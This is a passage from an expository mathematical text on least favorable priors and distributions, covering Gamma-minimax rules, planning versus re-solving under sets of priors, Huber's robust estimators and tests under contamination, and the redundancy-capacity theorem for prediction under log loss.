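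The least favorable mixture is only as believable as the candidates on the list. Chamberlain also suggests starting from one reasonable prior and comparing the largest risk of its Bayes rule with the minimax risk over all states. If the two are close, the rule does well by both standards. When the minimax risk is too hard to compute, the minimax risk over a finite list of states gives a lower bound, and the largest risk of any particular rule gives an upper bound. He applied this to a model of many units observed over several periods, to estimate how strongly each outcome depends on the previous one. The maximum-likelihood estimator's largest risk was fairly close to the lower bound.

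Qiu and Luedtke (2020), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge*, handle models with infinitely many parameters. Their state is the whole distribution $P$ that generates the data, and a finite number of inequalities define the set of priors:

$$\int \Phi_k(P)\,d\pi(P)\le c_k,\qquad k=1,\dots,K.$$

Each $\Phi_k$ measures some feature of $P$. One inequality might cap the expected value of the quantity of interest, and another might cap the probability that it lies in a given range.

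The algorithm replaces the space of distributions with a finite grid and searches for the estimator with the smallest worst-case average risk over priors on that grid. It then adds points to the grid and repeats. For a fixed estimator, finding the worst prior on the grid is a linear program, and some solution puts weight on at most $K+1$ points. The least favorable prior may put weight on many more, as the normal prior in the previous example does. Because a regular grid would be far too large in high dimensions, Qiu and Luedtke choose new points by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random search.

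The estimator can be a neural network that takes the data and the output of existing estimators as inputs, which gives it a good starting point. Qiu and Luedtke prove that, under certain conditions, the estimators converge to a Gamma-minimax estimator as the grid becomes finer. The proof assumes the algorithm solves each grid problem exactly, which is hard to ensure for neural networks because their risk is not convex in their weights. They tested the method on estimating entropy, a measure of diversity, and on predicting how many new species a further sample would contain. They expected prior information to matter more for the prediction, which is very difficult when the new sample is larger than the old one.

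### Planning before the data and choosing after

A statistician with a single prior gets the same result whether she chooses a complete rule in advance or waits for the data, updates the prior and then picks the best action. If she has a set of priors, fixing the Gamma-minimax rule before seeing the data can give a very different result from updating every prior in the set and then solving a new worst-case problem.

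Suppose the commuter, with the same barometer and losses as before, considers any chance of rain between 0.2 and 0.8 possible. Her best plan is still the minimax rule: she always carries the umbrella after a low reading and carries it with probability 2/7 after a high one. Her average loss is then 3/7, or about 0.43, under every prior in the set.

After a high reading, she updates each prior chance of rain $p$ to $p/(4-3p)$, so the updated chances run from about 0.06 to 0.5. Under the highest of them, following the plan has an expected loss of about 1.21. If she instead carries the umbrella with probability 3/4, her expected loss is 0.75 whatever the chance of rain, so she wants to abandon her plan. After a low reading, the chances run from 0.5 to about 0.94, and she carries the umbrella whether she follows the plan or reconsiders it.

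If she always re-solves the problem this way, her average loss is $0.8-0.65p$. At $p=0.2$ this is 0.67, much worse than the plan's 0.43. Each choice is optimal for the problem she was solving at the time. When she planned, a single prior had to apply to both readings. A 0.8 chance of rain makes her loss large after a high reading, but it also makes high readings less common and low readings nearly harmless. When she re-solves after a high reading, she no longer counts those two offsetting effects.

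In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2011) explain the conflict with two games against a bookie who chooses the distribution. If the bookie has to choose before the signal arrives, the best response is to follow the plan. If the bookie can choose after seeing the signal, the best response is to update every distribution and solve the problem again. The decision maker has to decide which bookie she wants protection from.

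Their example shows that re-solving can make information harmful. Someone must guess a binary outcome that is 1 with probability 2/3, and loses 1 if she is wrong. She first sees a binary signal but knows nothing about how it relates to the outcome. The best plan is to ignore the signal and guess 1, with an expected loss of 1/3. After either signal, however, the updated probability that the outcome is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1. If she re-solves at that point, she guesses by tossing a fair coin, and her expected loss rises to 1/2.

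The conflict disappears if the set of joint distributions is *rectangular*. Take the distribution of the signal from one member of the set. For each signal $x$, take the distribution of the state given $x$ from any member, possibly a different one each time. The set is rectangular if every combination

$$\mu(x)\,q_x(\theta)$$

is also in the set. Nature then gains nothing by waiting for the signal, since it can already arrange a separate worst case for each one. Grünwald and Halpern prove that, if the set is rectangular and every member gives each signal a positive probability, a rule is optimal in advance exactly when it is optimal after each signal. Their proof covers finite problems with any loss function.

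The commuter's set is not rectangular. A prior of 0.8 gives an updated chance of 0.5 after a high reading, and a prior of 0.2 gives 0.5 after a low one. Putting these together would describe a barometer that says nothing about the weather, and she has assumed that hers is right 80% of the time. If she adds all such combinations to the set, the re-solved rule becomes the better one:

| Rule after a high reading | Worst average loss, original set | Worst average loss, enlarged set |
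|---|---|---|
| Carry with probability 2/7 (the plan) | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Carry with probability 3/4 (re-solved) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Rectangularity is hard to satisfy in ordinary statistical problems. Lim (2026) points out in *Partially Identified Ambiguity* that when the likelihood is known and every observation is possible in every state, a set of priors can produce a rectangular set only if it contains a single prior. The plan and the re-solved choice can still agree in a particular problem. If the commuter's range is 0.2 to 0.5, she carries the umbrella after a low reading and leaves it after a high one under both. Updating only the least favorable prior also avoids the conflict, because the plan is always optimal on average against that prior.

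### When the data cannot settle the question

Sets of priors are especially common in *partially identified* problems, where even unlimited data would leave a range of possible answers. In Lim's example, an official must approve or reject a policy. Its effect in a study population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect $\theta$ in the target population is within 1 of that. She observes a binary signal that indicates the correct study effect with probability 0.9. Her loss is $-\theta$ if she approves and 0 if she rejects.

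Suppose she also believes that $\theta$ is zero on average. Its mean must then be $-t$ if the study effect is negative and $t$ if it is positive, for some $t$ between 1 and 3. Before seeing any data, her expected loss from "approve whatever happens" is 0. After an unfavorable signal, the expected effect is $-0.8t$, so the worst-case loss is 2.4, at $t=3$. After a favorable signal, the expected effect is $0.8t$, so the worst-case loss is −0.8, at $t=1$. The two signals are equally likely, so the worst-case losses average 0.8.

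She hasn't learned anything yet, but the prospect of updating has made the same action look worse. This is because Nature used $t=3$ after one signal and $t=1$ after the other, which together imply a prior she had ruled out, under which $\theta$ averages −0.8.

Lim proves when this cannot happen, for sets of priors that all imply the same distribution of the data. Averaging the updated sets over the possible data must give back the original set. It does so exactly when the original set combines one fixed distribution over everything the data could reveal with a separate set of distributions over what remains unknown for each value they could reveal. Nature must be free to choose from each of these separate sets independently. The official's set fails only because the zero-mean condition makes one choice depend on the other.

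Lim uses the plan made in advance as the benchmark and argues that re-solving is justified only for sets with this structure. Even then, the two methods can disagree because re-solving lets Nature vary the unrevealed part with the signal. Lim accepts this as real caution, since no data could show that it is wrong. It does not bring in priors that the decision maker had excluded.

This result affects how statisticians should build their sets of priors. One common method allows all distributions within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence of a benchmark. The resulting set has the required structure if the statistician applies the limit separately to each distribution over what remains unknown, but generally not if she applies one limit to the whole prior. For sets with this structure, Lim also proves that a more informative experiment is never less valuable to someone who re-solves, so the harm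 from free information in Grünwald and Halpern's guessing game cannot occur.

### Agents that act over time

An agent that acts repeatedly needs a *policy*, which specifies an action for every history it might observe. The agent is now uncertain about the environment, which determines what it observes after each action. If there are finitely many actions, observations and steps, the agent has finitely many deterministic policies. The earlier theorems then apply to any closed set of environments, so there is a least favorable prior over the set, and every minimax policy is Bayes against it. If the set also contains all mixtures of its members, a single environment is least favorable.

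This may constrain the agent's behavior very little. Suppose the agent receives a dollar in the first step with an unknown probability $p$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. If it doesn't get the dollar, the game ends. If it does, it can take or refuse a second one. In the worst environment, $p$ is 0 and every policy earns nothing, so a policy that refuses the second dollar is minimax. It is also Bayes against this least favorable environment, because the choice never arises there. In general, a minimax policy can behave arbitrarily after histories that the worst environment rules out, provided that this does not create a new worst case.

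Changing the set slightly, so that $p$ is at least some positive $\varepsilon$, removes the problem. Taking the second dollar then guarantees an expected gain of $2\varepsilon$, while refusing it guarantees only $\varepsilon$. Letting $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero selects the sensible policy from the minimax policies. The infinitesimal priors in the theory of admissibility work in much the same way, by giving some weight to every state.

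Agents also face the conflict between planning and re-solving, possibly at every step. The conflict disappears at a given history if Nature's options from then on do not depend on its choices elsewhere in the game and every environment gives that history positive probability. The agent's overall worst-case payoff then increases with its worst-case payoff from that point on, so any minimax policy is also minimax for the remaining game. This is the sequential counterpart of rectangularity.

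Vanessa Kosoy helped develop infra-Bayesianism, a theory of such agents. Her paper *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* studies how they can learn when they repeatedly choose among several options, or "arms". Each arm has a fixed but unknown set of outcome distributions, and in every round an adversary picks a distribution from the chosen arm's set. The agent can't learn to predict which distribution will come next, so Kosoy measures its regret against the value of the game, which is the payoff it could guarantee if it knew the sets. For some classes of problem, she gives an algorithm and proves an upper limit on this regret. A policy can stay within such a limit without being Bayes-optimal for any single distribution in the sets.

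## Huber's least favorable distributions for contaminated data, from 1964

A Gamma-minimax statistician doubts her prior but usually trusts her model of how the data arise. In the 1960s Peter Huber studied a statistician who uses no prior and whose model is only roughly right. Most measurements follow the model, but a few come from errors such as a misread dial or a failing sensor. Nature therefore chooses a distribution of the data. Huber found the least favorable choice explicitly for two basic tasks, estimating the center of a set of measurements and testing one hypothesis against another.

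### Contamination neighborhoods

Let $P^\circ$ be the distribution that the model predicts, and let $\varepsilon$ be a small share. The *contamination neighborhood* of $P^\circ$ is the ambiguity set

$$\mathcal P_\varepsilon(P^\circ)=\{(1-\varepsilon)P^\circ+\varepsilon H:\ H\text{ any distribution}\}.$$

Each observation follows the model $P^\circ$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and $H$ otherwise. The statistician knows $P^\circ$ and $\varepsilon$ but not $H$. Nature may choose any density $p$ that is at least $(1-\varepsilon)p^\circ$ everywhere, so it can put the remaining probability $\varepsilon$ anywhere.

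Fauß and colleagues recommend this set when a few readings may be badly wrong, as with bursts of radio interference. They consider it too pessimistic when the data have a limited range, because gross errors are then easy to spot. It can also be too optimistic, since in many applications every reading is slightly off.

### Estimating a center

Suppose each measurement is an unknown $\theta$ plus an error. The errors are standard normal, except for a share $\varepsilon$ that follows some other distribution symmetric about zero. Even a small $\varepsilon$ can greatly increase the variance of the sample mean. If 5% of the errors have a standard deviation of 10, the mean of $n$ measurements has variance $5.95/n$ instead of $1/n$.

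Huber's 1964 paper considered estimates $T$ that solve $\sum_i\psi(X_i-T)=0$, where the function $\psi$ controls how much each measurement counts. Taking $\psi(x)=x$ gives the mean, and taking the sign of $x$ gives the median. In large samples, under regularity conditions, the variance of $T$ is about $V(\psi,F)/n$, where $F$ is the distribution of the errors and

$$V(\psi,F)=\frac{\int\psi^2\,dF}{\left(\int\psi'\,dF\right)^2}.$$

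If the statistician knew the error density $f$, the best $\psi$ would be $-f'/f$, which gives the maximum-likelihood estimator. Its variance is $1/(n\,I(F))$, where $I(F)=\int (f'/f)^2f\,dx$ is the *Fisher information*. So $1/I(F)$ corresponds to the Bayes risk, and the least favorable distribution is the one with the least Fisher information.

To find it, write $g=\sqrt f$, so that $I(F)=4\int (g')^2dx$. Nature wants $g$ to change as slowly as possible, but $\int g^2dx$ must equal 1 and $f$ must stay above its floor. Wherever $f$ is above the floor, the calculus of variations gives $g''=cg$ for some positive constant $c$, and the solutions that die away in the tails are exponentials. In the middle, $f$ lies on the floor. The pieces have to join smoothly at some cutoff $k$. The logarithm of the normal density has slope $-k$ there, so the tail must fall like $e^{-kx}$:

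$$f_0(x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2}, & |x|\le k,\\[2mm] \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{k^2/2-k|x|}, & |x|>k.\end{cases}$$

The density must integrate to 1, which links $k$ to $\varepsilon$. With $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ for the standard normal density and distribution function, the condition is

$$\frac{2\varphi(k)}{k}-2\Phi(-k)=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

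For $\varepsilon=0.05$ the right side is 0.0526. At $k=1.4$ the left side is 0.0524, so the cutoff is about 1.4. The cutoff grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ falls to 0, which gives the mean, and shrinks to 0 as $\varepsilon$ approaches 1, which gives the median.

The maximum-likelihood estimator for $f_0$ uses

$$\psi_0(x)=-\frac{f_0'(x)}{f_0(x)}=\max\{-k,\min\{k,x\}\}.$$

Huber's estimator treats errors up to size $k$ as the mean does and counts every larger error as if it had size $k$. For the readings −0.5, 0, 0.3, 1 and 20, the mean is 4.16, while Huber's estimate with $k=1.4$ is 0.55. The estimate would still be 0.55 if the last reading were 2,000.

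This estimator and $f_0$ form a saddle point. Under $f_0$, no other $\psi$ does better than maximum likelihood. For the other inequality, suppose $\psi_0$ is fixed and the contamination varies. The numerator of $V$ is largest when all the contamination lies beyond $k$, where $\psi_0^2$ has its maximum $k^2$. The denominator is also smallest then, because $\psi_0'$ is 0 beyond $k$. All the contamination in $f_0$ lies beyond $k$, so $f_0$ is a worst case for $\psi_0$.

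Huber's estimator has the same large-sample variance under any symmetric contamination beyond the cutoff as it does under $f_0$. This would be true, for example, if every bad reading were −1,000 or 1,000, with equal probability. But a statistician who knew this could discard those readings, so that distribution is far from least favorable.

With 5% contamination, the worst-case variance of Huber's estimator is about $1.26/n$. On clean normal data its variance is about $1.05/n$, roughly 5% higher than the sample mean's. The worst-case guarantee applies to large samples and assumes that the contamination is symmetric and that the statistician knows the scale of the normal errors.

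### Testing one hypothesis against another

In 1965 Huber studied tests between two known densities, $p_0$ and $p_1$, each surrounded by a contamination neighborhood. The usual test multiplies the likelihood ratios $p_1/p_0$ of all the observations and compares the product with a threshold, so one observation with an extremely small or large ratio can decide the outcome.

When $p_0$ is the correct model, Nature wants observations that point to $p_1$, so it puts its share $\varepsilon$ where $p_1/p_0$ is highest. Piling too much on one spot would defeat the purpose, because observations there would no longer favor $p_1$ so strongly. Nature therefore levels the ratio off at a cap $c''$. When $p_1$ is correct, it does the reverse and raises the lowest ratios to a floor $c'$. The least favorable densities are

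$$q_0=(1-\varepsilon)\max\{p_0,\;p_1/c''\},\qquad q_1=(1-\varepsilon)\max\{p_1,\;c'p_0\},$$

with $c''$ and $c'$ chosen so that each integrates to 1. As long as the two neighborhoods do not overlap, $c'<c''$ and the ratio of the pair is a clipped version of the original:

$$\frac{q_1}{q_0}=\min\{c'',\max\{c',\,p_1/p_0\}\}.$$

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a machine is in good condition or worn. Each sensor reading is quiet, humming or grinding, and up to 5% of readings may be unrelated to the machine.

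| Reading | $p_0$ (sound) | $p_1$ (worn) | $p_1/p_0$ | $q_0$ | $q_1$ | $q_1/q_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.5700 | 0.335 | 0.59 |
| Humming | 0.39 | 0.50 | 1.28 | 0.3705 | 0.475 | 1.28 |
| Grinding | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.0595 | 0.190 | 3.19 |

The least favorable distributions put the whole 5% contamination on grinding readings for a sound machine and on quiet readings for a worn one. Suppose the inspector gets one grinding reading and four quiet ones. The original likelihood ratios multiply to 1.25, which favors "worn", but the clipped ratios multiply to 0.38, which favors "sound". If the contaminated share could exceed about 23%, the two neighborhoods would overlap and no test could be guaranteed to do better than guessing.

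The same pair works for every threshold. Take any $\lambda$ from $c'$ up to, but not including, $c''$, and any $P_0$ in the neighborhood of $p_0$. Contamination can raise the probability that the clipped ratio exceeds $\lambda$ by at most $\varepsilon$, so

$$P_0\!\left[\tfrac{q_1}{q_0}>\lambda\right]\le(1-\varepsilon)\,P_0^\circ\!\left[\tfrac{q_1}{q_0}>\lambda\right]+\varepsilon,$$

where $P_0^\circ$ is the uncontaminated distribution. Under $Q_0$ all the contamination lies where the ratio equals $c''$, so $Q_0$ attains this bound for every such $\lambda$ at once. For thresholds outside this range the probability is 0 or 1 under every distribution. The argument for misses under $Q_1$ is the same.

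It also works for every sample size. Because $Q_0$ makes high ratios most likely, we can match each observation from $P_0$ with one from $Q_0$ whose ratio is at least as large. The product of the ratios is then also at least as large under $Q_0$, so $Q_0$ still produces the most false alarms. Fauß and colleagues add that letting the observations depend on one another doesn't make the worst case any worse, provided that each observation's conditional distribution given the earlier ones stays in the neighborhood.

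### Optimal for one data distribution, with no prior on the parameter

Huber's rules resemble Bayes rules in that each is optimal for a single distribution of the data, but that distribution doesn't specify how likely the different states are. In the location problem, a statistician convinced that the errors follow $f_0$ would get much the same estimate in large samples with any smooth, positive prior for $\theta$. In testing, the inspector can use the clipped ratios with any prior odds, because the odds affect only the threshold.

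The least favorable pair is also hard to interpret as a belief about the data, because $q_0$ depends on the alternative. In the table, readings from a sound machine include extra grinding only because worn machines grind. If the inspector were testing for a loose belt that makes the machine hum more often, the 5% would move to humming, even though the sound machine and the sensor were the same.

### Capacities

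In 1973 Huber and Volker Strassen showed which other ambiguity sets have such pairs. For a set of distributions, let $v(A)$ be the largest probability that any member gives to the event $A$. For a contamination neighborhood this is $(1-\varepsilon)P^\circ(A)+\varepsilon$ whenever $A$ is not empty. The function $v$ is a *2-alternating capacity* if, besides some continuity conditions,

$$v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B)\le v(A)+v(B)$$

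for all events $A$ and $B$. Huber and Strassen proved that a least favorable pair exists, for all thresholds and sample sizes, when each hypothesis consists of every distribution that stays below such a capacity.

With finitely many outcomes, the inequality holds exactly when, for every nested sequence of events, some distribution in the set maximizes the probabilities of all the events at once. The events "the ratio exceeds $\lambda$" are nested because raising $\lambda$ shrinks them, so one distribution can maximize the probability of a false alarm at every threshold.

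The two distributions in the pair are also as similar as possible by many measures at once. In *Old Bands, New Tracks*, Fauß and Zoubir (2015) restate Huber and Strassen's result that a pair is least favorable if it minimizes all *f-divergences*, a family of measures of the difference between distributions that includes Kullback–Leibler divergence. They propose a simpler criterion, that the pair maximize $\int\min\{p_0,\lambda p_1\}\,dx$ for every $\lambda\ge0$. This integral is the smallest weighted sum of the two error probabilities that any test can attain with one observation.

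Economists have applied the theorem to models that do not make a unique prediction. Suppose a market has room for only one of two firms, and the model does not determine which will enter. Each parameter value then allows a set of outcome distributions. Kaido and Zhang (2019), in *Robust Likelihood Ratio Tests for Incomplete Economic Models*, find the least favorable pair for one market and prove that the pair for many markets is the product of the single-market pairs. This holds even if the choice of entrant is related across markets in some unknown way, as long as the unobserved influences on profits are independent.

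### Where no pair exists

Sets defined by a limit on Kullback–Leibler, chi-squared or Hellinger divergence generally have no least favorable pair in this strong sense. Suppose a model has three equally likely outcomes and the set is defined by a limit on Kullback–Leibler divergence. The distribution that makes outcome 3 most likely gives outcomes 1 and 2 equal probability, while the one that makes "2 or 3" most likely gives outcomes 2 and 3 equal probability. So no single distribution maximizes both probabilities, even though the events are nested. In a contamination model, putting all the contamination on outcome 3 maximizes both.

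A minimax test can still exist for these sets, but its least favorable distributions change with the threshold and the sample size. For a single chosen threshold, Fauß and colleagues replace the divergence limit with a *density band*, a set of densities that lie between a lower and an upper curve. For one observation at that threshold, the band has the same least favorable pair as the original set. Within the band, that pair remains least favorable for every threshold and sample size. The two sets differ, so this stronger guarantee holds for the band but not necessarily for the original set.

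Bands also lead to different tests. In some cases the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 over a range of observations, so the test ignores them. These observations are ambiguous, because small errors in the model could explain the weak evidence they seem to give. Robust estimators that discard data usually drop the extreme values instead.

With three or more hypotheses, Fauß and colleagues find no strong least favorable distributions for any useful ambiguity set. Making the first hypothesis harder to tell from the second can make it easier to tell from the third. Exact minimax tests become possible again if the number of observations can depend on the data.

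### Least favorable data need not be wild

Neither of Huber's solutions has heavy tails, although robust methods are often introduced as protection against them. The tails of $f_0$ are exponential, much lighter than those of distributions with infinite variance. The tails in the testing problem can be even lighter. If the hypotheses are normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 1, the upper tail of $q_0$ is a scaled copy of the normal density with mean 1.

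The most misleading observation in a test is one that looks like ordinary data from the wrong hypothesis. Fauß and colleagues illustrate this with two normal distributions and 25% contamination. The worst contamination lies in the same range as the clean data, so a check for extreme values alone would miss it. They compare part of this contamination to a defective sensor whose readings hover around a small negative value.

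### Neighborhoods around samples

Huber assumed that the statistician knows $p_0$ and $p_1$, but often she has only a few examples from each hypothesis. Xie, Gao and Xie (2021) point out in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* that his formulas fail if she replaces $p_0$ and $p_1$ with the empirical distributions of her samples. With continuous measurements the two samples share no values, so every likelihood ratio is zero or infinite, and she cannot use the resulting least favorable pair to classify a new value.

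Xie and colleagues instead use the *Wasserstein distance*. To compute it, consider every way of turning one distribution into another by moving probability, add up each amount moved times the distance it moves, and take the smallest total. Machine-learning researchers use the same kind of neighborhood when training models. Probability can now move to new values, but moving it farther adds more to the Wasserstein distance. Xie and colleagues prove that min-max equals max-min in this problem and that some least favorable pair puts all its probability on the observed values. Solving a finite convex program gives such a pair.

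In one of their examples, the first hypothesis has a single sample at −2, the second has samples at 1 and 3, and each distribution can move at a total cost of up to 1:

| Value | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.43 |

The two distributions tie at 1, so any decision there is optimal against this pair, but the minimax test chooses the first hypothesis with probability 0.4. If the sample at 1 had been at 2, farther from −2, that probability would be 0.2.

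Unlike Huber's pair, this one is least favorable only for a single new observation. For a batch, Xie and colleagues apply the test to each observation and combine the decisions by vote. They prove that the error probability falls exponentially with batch size if the test's worst-case risk, the sum of its two error probabilities, is below 1/2. The risk in the example above is 0.60, so this guarantee does not apply.

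### Stopping at any time

Huber's 1965 paper also included a test that takes observations one at a time and stops when the product of clipped ratios reaches an upper or lower limit. He did not explain how to set these limits to get a chosen false-alarm rate. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) gives a rule that stays valid no matter how the user decides when to stop.

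The clipped ratio has a mean of exactly 1 under $Q_0$, and $Q_0$ makes high ratios most likely, so its mean is at most 1 throughout the contamination neighborhood. Saha and Ramdas want to cover a larger set, in which no event's probability differs from the model's by more than $\varepsilon$ (a *total-variation* ball). They therefore divide each ratio by

$$\mathbb E_{p_0}\!\left[\tfrac{q_1}{q_0}\right]+(c''-c')\,\varepsilon .$$

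For the inspector this number is about 1.015, so a grinding reading multiplies her evidence by 3.15 instead of 3.19. If the machine is sound, the running product does not drift upward, and the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. She can therefore check the product after every reading and declare the machine worn if it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses each reading's contamination after seeing the earlier ones. As $\varepsilon$ tends to 0, the rate at which evidence grows against a false hypothesis approaches that of the best test for clean data.

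### How many observations a robust test needs

Because the least favorable pair reduces a robust test to an ordinary one, it also determines how much data the test needs. In May 2026, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, used this to study how that amount depends on $\varepsilon$. To bring the sum of the two error probabilities down to 1/10, a test needs a number of observations of the order of

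$$\frac{1}{\sum_x\big(\sqrt{q_0(x)}-\sqrt{q_1(x)}\big)^2}.$$

This number can jump when $\varepsilon$ barely changes. In their example, $\eta$ is small and there are three outcomes. One hypothesis gives them probabilities $\tfrac12-10\eta$, $\tfrac12+8\eta$ and $2\eta$, and the other gives $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and 0. On clean data, a single observation of the third outcome shows that the first hypothesis is true. If the contaminated share is $\eta$, Nature cannot make the third outcome equally common under both hypotheses, and the test needs of the order of $1/\eta$ observations. Nature can do so at a share just under $2\eta$, and the number rises to the order of $1/\eta^2$. For $\eta=0.001$, ignoring constant factors, it rises from a thousand to a million. Most of the rise can occur in a narrow range just below the share at which the third outcome becomes equally common.

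Guessing $\varepsilon$ slightly too low can be worse. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct a case in which a test designed for slightly too little contamination fails completely, with the sum of its error probabilities tending to 1 as the data accumulate. But a very small change in $\varepsilon$, of the order of $\varepsilon^2$, alters the required number of observations by at most a constant factor.

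They also found the least favorable pair for the problem in which Nature removes observations instead of adding them, as when a sensor fails to report some readings. The capacity is then $\min\{(1+\varepsilon)P^\circ(A),1\}$, and the likelihood ratio is again clipped.

### Beyond least favorable pairs

In an easier case, evidence grows more slowly with a test built for the least favorable pair than with a test designed for that case. Suppose the inspector's machine is badly worn and gives quiet, humming and grinding readings with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The logarithm of her evidence grows by about 0.79 per reading with the 2024 test, but would grow by about 1.42 with a test designed for this machine that has the same protection against false alarms.

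*Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to approach the higher rate without knowing the machine's true distribution in advance. The null hypothesis is a total-variation ball around a known distribution $P$ on $d$ outcomes, and the alternative is everything outside it. No useful least favorable pair exists, because some alternatives lie arbitrarily close to the ball. If the statistician knew the true distribution $S$, she could find the member $R_S$ of the ball that is closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best test would multiply the ratios $S/R_S$, which are clipped versions of $S/P$. Least favorable distributions therefore still exist, but there is a separate one for each alternative.

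Since she does not know $S$, the test estimates it before each reading from the earlier ones, adding one to every count so that no estimate is zero. A poor estimate slows the growth of the evidence but cannot raise the false-alarm rate. After $n$ readings, the expected cost of learning $S$, on the log scale, is at most

$$\log\binom{n+d-1}{d-1}.$$

For 100 readings and three outcomes, this is about 8.5. The inspector's expected log evidence would then be at least 133, compared with 79 for the test based on the least favorable pair. With only a few readings, the loss from learning could cancel the gain.

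For a fixed alternative that gives every outcome positive probability, the expected time to reject approaches the smallest possible as the allowed false-alarm rate tends to 0. Detecting alternatives very close to the ball requires a different method, which bets on whichever event has most exceeded its allowed probability so far. Saha and Ramdas average the two kinds of evidence, which loses at most $\log 2$ on the log scale and keeps both guarantees.

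## Least favorable priors for prediction under log loss, from 1973

Huber's statistician had a nearly correct model, but a forecaster or an engineer writing compression software may know only that the data come from one of several *sources*, each with its own probability distribution. In 1973 the engineer Lee Davisson studied how much not knowing the source increases the loss. Within a decade, he and others had shown that the smallest achievable worst-case increase equals a quantity from communication theory, and that the least favorable prior is the one under which the data provide the most information about the source.

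### Log loss and redundancy

Under *log loss*, a forecaster who assigned probability $q$ to the outcome that occurred loses $-\log_2 q$ bits. For example, she loses 3 bits if $q = 1/8$. Log loss also measures compression, because a program built on the distribution $Q$ can store the data $x$ in about $-\log_2 Q(x)$ bits.

If the true source is $P_\theta$, her expected loss exceeds that of someone who knows the source by

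$$D(P_\theta\|Q)=\sum_x P_\theta(x)\log_2\frac{P_\theta(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which engineers call the *redundancy* of $Q$. When the data $x$ is a whole sequence, $Q(x)$ is the product of her successive forecasts, and the redundancy is her total excess loss.

The worst case in this section is the largest redundancy, not the largest loss. Redundancy excludes the loss that no forecaster can avoid, such as the average of 1 bit per toss for a fair coin.

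### The redundancy-capacity theorem

Let $w$ be a prior over the sources and $P_w$ the mixture it produces. For any forecast $Q$,

$$\int D(P_\theta\|Q)\,dw(\theta)=I(w)+D(P_w\|Q),\qquad I(w)=\int D(P_\theta\|P_w)\,dw(\theta).$$

The last term is zero if $Q=P_w$ and positive otherwise, so the mixture is the only Bayes rule against $w$, and the Bayes risk is $I(w)$. This is the *mutual information* between source and data, which measures how much we expect to learn from the data about which source produced them. The largest value of $I(w)$ over all $w$ is the *capacity* $C$ of the communication channel in which a sender chooses the source and a receiver sees only the data.

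The theorem states that the minimax redundancy equals $C$ and that the mixture under a capacity-achieving prior attains it. One half is immediate, since no forecast can have a largest redundancy below any prior's Bayes risk. For the other half, Bondaschi and Gastpar (2025), in *The Conditional Regret-Capacity Theorem for Batch Universal Prediction*, use an argument that also works here. Suppose $w^*$ attains the capacity, and move a small share $t$ of its weight to one source $\theta$. Call the new prior $w_t$. Its mutual information is at most $C$, and it satisfies

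$$I(w_t)=(1-t)\int D(P_{\theta'}\|P_{w_t})\,dw^*(\theta')+t\,D(P_\theta\|P_{w_t})\ \ge\ (1-t)\,C+t\,D(P_\theta\|P_{w_t}).$$

So $D(P_\theta\|P_{w_t})\le C$ for every positive $t$. Letting $t$ shrink to zero gives $D(P_\theta\|P_{w^*})\le C$ for every source, which makes $w^*$ and its mixture a saddle point.

In matching pennies, a Bayes rule against the least favorable distribution could fail to be minimax because several rules tied. Log loss has no such ties, so the Bayes forecast under any capacity-achieving prior is the minimax forecast. If there are several such priors, they all produce the same mixture.

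Robert Gallager proved the theorem in an unpublished report of 1979, and Davisson and Alberto Leon-Garcia published a proof in 1980. Both proofs covered data with finitely many possible values. Ryabko (1981), in *Comments on "A source matching approach to finding minimax codes"*, pointed out another derivation. Haussler (1996), in *A General Minimax Result for Relative Entropy*, extended the result to very general data, including real numbers. The max-min and min-max values are still equal, and some minimax forecast is either a mixture or a limit of mixtures. Both values can be infinite, as they are for normal distributions with an unrestricted mean, and every forecast is then minimax.

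### Always 0, or a fair coin

Suppose one source always emits 0 and the other is a fair coin that emits 0 or 1. The forecaster predicts one symbol. If the prior gives the coin weight $w$, the mixture gives 1 a probability of $q=w/2$, and the redundancies are

$$-\log_2(1-q)\ \text{ for the constant source},\qquad -1-\tfrac12\log_2\big(q(1-q)\big)\ \text{ for the coin}.$$

The two redundancies are equal when $q/(1-q)=1/4$, so $q=0.2$ and $w=0.4$. The minimax forecast gives 0 a probability of 0.8, and its redundancy is $\log_2(5/4)\approx0.32$ bits under both sources. Yagli, Altuğ and Verdú (2017), in *Minimax Rényi Redundancy*, work through the same pair of sources, which engineers call a Z-channel.

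A prior with even odds would be slightly easier for the forecaster. The redundancies would be 0.42 bits for the constant source and 0.21 bits for the coin, an average of 0.31 bits.

If she has to predict two symbols, the weight on the coin rises to about 0.43 and the redundancy to 0.56 bits. Her probability that the first symbol is 0 falls from 0.80 to 0.79, although she has no new evidence about the source. As the sequence gets longer, the weight approaches 1/2 and the redundancy approaches 1 bit, which is the information needed to identify one of two equally likely sources.

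### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

With more sources, the equations rarely have a neat solution. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently published an algorithm in 1972 that computes the capacity-achieving prior for finitely many sources and outcomes. It alternates between the two players. The forecaster replies to the current prior with its mixture, which is her best response. Nature then multiplies the weight of each source by an exponential of its redundancy and rescales the weights to sum to 1:

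$$w_i\ \leftarrow\ \frac{w_i\,e^{D(P_i\|P_w)}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{D(P_j\|P_w)}},$$

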